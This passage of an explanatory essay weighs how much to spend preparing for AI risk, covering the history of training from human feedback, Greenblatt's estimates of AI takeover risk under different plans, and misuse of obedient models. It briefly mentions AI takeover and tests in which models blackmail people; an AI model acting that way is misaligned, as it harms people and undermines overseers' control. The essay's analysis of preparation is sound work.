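With more time, the best amount to spend per year falls but the total rises, because there are more years in which to reduce the risk. If a plateau only delayed the danger, governments should spread their spending over more years. If it also cut the risk to 0.1%, the best amount in Jones's model would again be zero.

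Ord thinks that governments and most of society do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but that specialists may neglect projects that take five years or more. He doesn't think uncertainty about when it will arrive is a reason to wait. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the 80% chance that it won't.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt also worry that if people who warn about AI seem certain it will arrive soon, a plateau could discredit them and make it harder to prepare for a late arrival. Giving a range of dates can reduce that danger, as Ord does with his 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

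### When things go well because people prepared

A low estimate of the risk may already include the effect of preparation. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If astronomers found one, people would probably try to deflect it and might well succeed. The chance of extinction is therefore lower than the chance of finding such an asteroid, but this doesn't make deflection unnecessary.

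The same mistake is possible with AI. If the risk is 20% without a safety program and 5% with it, the program removes three-quarters of the risk. A government that looked only at the 5% might cancel the program, which would raise the risk back to 20%.

Training from human feedback, which helped turn language models into useful assistants, began partly as preparation. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on long-term AI safety, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. A separate model learned to predict the answers, and the robot's training rewarded movements that this model rated highly. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later used the same general method to train ChatGPT.

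So some of the good behavior of today's models comes from research by people who expected trouble, though it is hard to say how much. Companies wanted products that followed instructions, so they would probably have developed something similar in time. Ord warned that this can happen with early work. The method also made chatbots more useful, which attracted investment and may have brought dangerous AI closer.

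Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job but does not think everyone should quit. He told alignment researchers at Anthropic that their good work was part of the reason for his optimism and that they should keep at it. If everybody stopped, he wrote, "we'd be in terrible shape".

Garriga-Alonso's position makes sense if extra work has diminishing returns. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, one more researcher adds a tenth as much to a field of 1,000 as to a field of 100. The next researcher may therefore do more good elsewhere, even though the field as a whole is still worth far more than it costs. If alignment is easy, that is a better reason to slow the growth of alignment research than to end it.

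Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% to 75%, depending on the level of political will. The 7% estimate assumes the most demanding plan, with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, so it isn't a reason to relax. In a less demanding plan, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months over its rivals. These figures are one person's judgment, but they show how a single risk estimate can hide a large effect of preparation.

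Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, who coauthored a leading AI textbook, thinks companies could build safe AI but will not do so without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors.

When a disaster doesn't happen, anyone who prepared for it can claim to have prevented it, and this can become another way to avoid being wrong. Comparisons can limit this. Experiments with and without a particular kind of training, like those on blackmail, show whether the training changed a model's behavior in tests. We can also compare developers who do different amounts of alignment work. If careless developers' models behaved as well on hard tests as careful developers' models, much of the extra work was probably unnecessary, unless the careless developers had copied methods that others had worked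 out.

### Dangers that remain if alignment is easy

Leike warns in *Alignment is not solved* that an AI system that is easy to steer can easily be steered toward harm. Jones imagines a data center full of AI systems as good at biochemistry as Nobel laureates, which someone could use to invent a virus ten times as deadly as smallpox. If all eight billion people could do this and only one in a billion wanted to, there would be eight attempts.

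Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but that protects people only as long as nobody can remove the training. Where anyone can download a model, defense also depends on measures that better alignment does not provide, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies.

Governments could misuse obedient AI too. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak warns of "a country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning a government with a vast staff of AI tax inspectors. A ruler who needs thousands of human officials has to consider that they can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. Perfectly obedient AI agents would remove this check. Barak, who works on making AI follow people's intentions faithfully, wants laws that protect democracy and individual freedom.

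People could also lose influence without anyone giving a malicious order. If companies that let AI make most of their decisions keep outcompeting those that do not, human workers and managers may gradually lose their influence, even if every system does what its owner asks.

Easy alignment should therefore change what people prepare for more than whether they prepare. Suppose the total risk is 20%, with 12 percentage points from misalignment and 8 from misuse. Easy alignment then cuts the misalignment risk to 2 points but raises the misuse risk to 10, because more people have capable, obedient models. The total falls to 12%. With the same loss of 1,000,000 units, the value of a measure that removes 1% of the misalignment risk falls from 1,200 to 200, while the value of one that removes 1% of the misuse risk rises from 800 to 1,000. If each measure costs 500, only the one against misuse is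 still worthwhile.

Barak considers society's lack of preparation the worst news in AI safety, even though he thinks alignment is improving. In his view, governments are not preparing for biological and cyber threats, economic disruption or threats to democracy, and are not cooperating internationally on AI safety. He calls this perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he doesn't think a pause is feasible and is not confident governments would use the extra time wisely.
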